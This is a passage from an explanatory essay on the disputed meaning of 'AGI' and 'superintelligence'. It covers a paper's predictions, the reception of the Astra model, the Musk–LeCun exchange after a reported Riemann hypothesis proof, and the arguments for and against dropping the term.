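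The paper predicts that evidence of greater ability won't by itself end the disagreement. It used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the common argument that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The argument could succeed if AGI is defined by performance at chosen tasks. It failed under definitions based on the full profile of human abilities or on efficient learning, and was undecided under economic definitions.

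Astra's reception fits this prediction, since the model did far better than its predecessors and people still disagreed about whether it was AGI. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Astra may not be capable enough yet. If a system could learn any job as quickly as a person and do it equally well, most current critics would probably call it AGI.

The paper also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who can change it. These questions apply to sceptics and benchmark designers as well as to companies. ARC Prize, for example, largely controls the design of its own test.

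Another possibility is that AGI has no exact threshold, just as the Alps have no exact border. A traveller can't name the minute when she entered them, but after a few hours she is certainly there. This fits Brockman's remark that the threshold lies somewhere around Astra. The explanation works only if people roughly agree on what AGI is, however, and Bach and Agüera y Arcas mean very different things by the term.

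### The same argument about superintelligence

By November the dispute had spread to the word "superintelligence". On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence in his post.

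The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there are still no cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. One commenter answered that "technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). The comment raises again the problem of prior knowledge in Chollet's definition of intelligence. Even a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not make a system superintelligent under Bostrom's definition because, like playing chess, it is an achievement in only one domain.

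### Whether to drop the term

Sam Altman has called AGI a "very poorly defined" and irrelevant marketing term, according to Information Age. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had already gone further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), arguing that the term creates an illusion of agreement about the field's goals and hides choices about values behind what looks like a technical goal. They recommended more specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider range of people. This is good advice for anyone funding research, because it is clear whether a project to detect tuberculosis from chest X-rays has succeeded, while people building AGI can claim success by choosing a definition that fits their system.

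But there are reasons to keep the term "AGI" for other purposes. Early researchers adopted it because they had no good name for breadth, and people still need a name to distinguish a model that will attempt almost anything from a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. A list of specific goals doesn't give them one. Replacing the term might not help either, since Musk and LeCun disagreed about "superintelligence" in much the same way.

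People can also use a contested word well in clear cases. Nobody in this dispute would call a thermostat or a chess engine an AGI, and nearly everyone would accept that the human employee has general intelligence. They disagree about the chatbot and the AI agent, and there a speaker can avoid most of the confusion by saying which definition she means. A company deciding whether Astra can move its billing system without supervision doesn't need the word, because it can test the model on a copy of the database.
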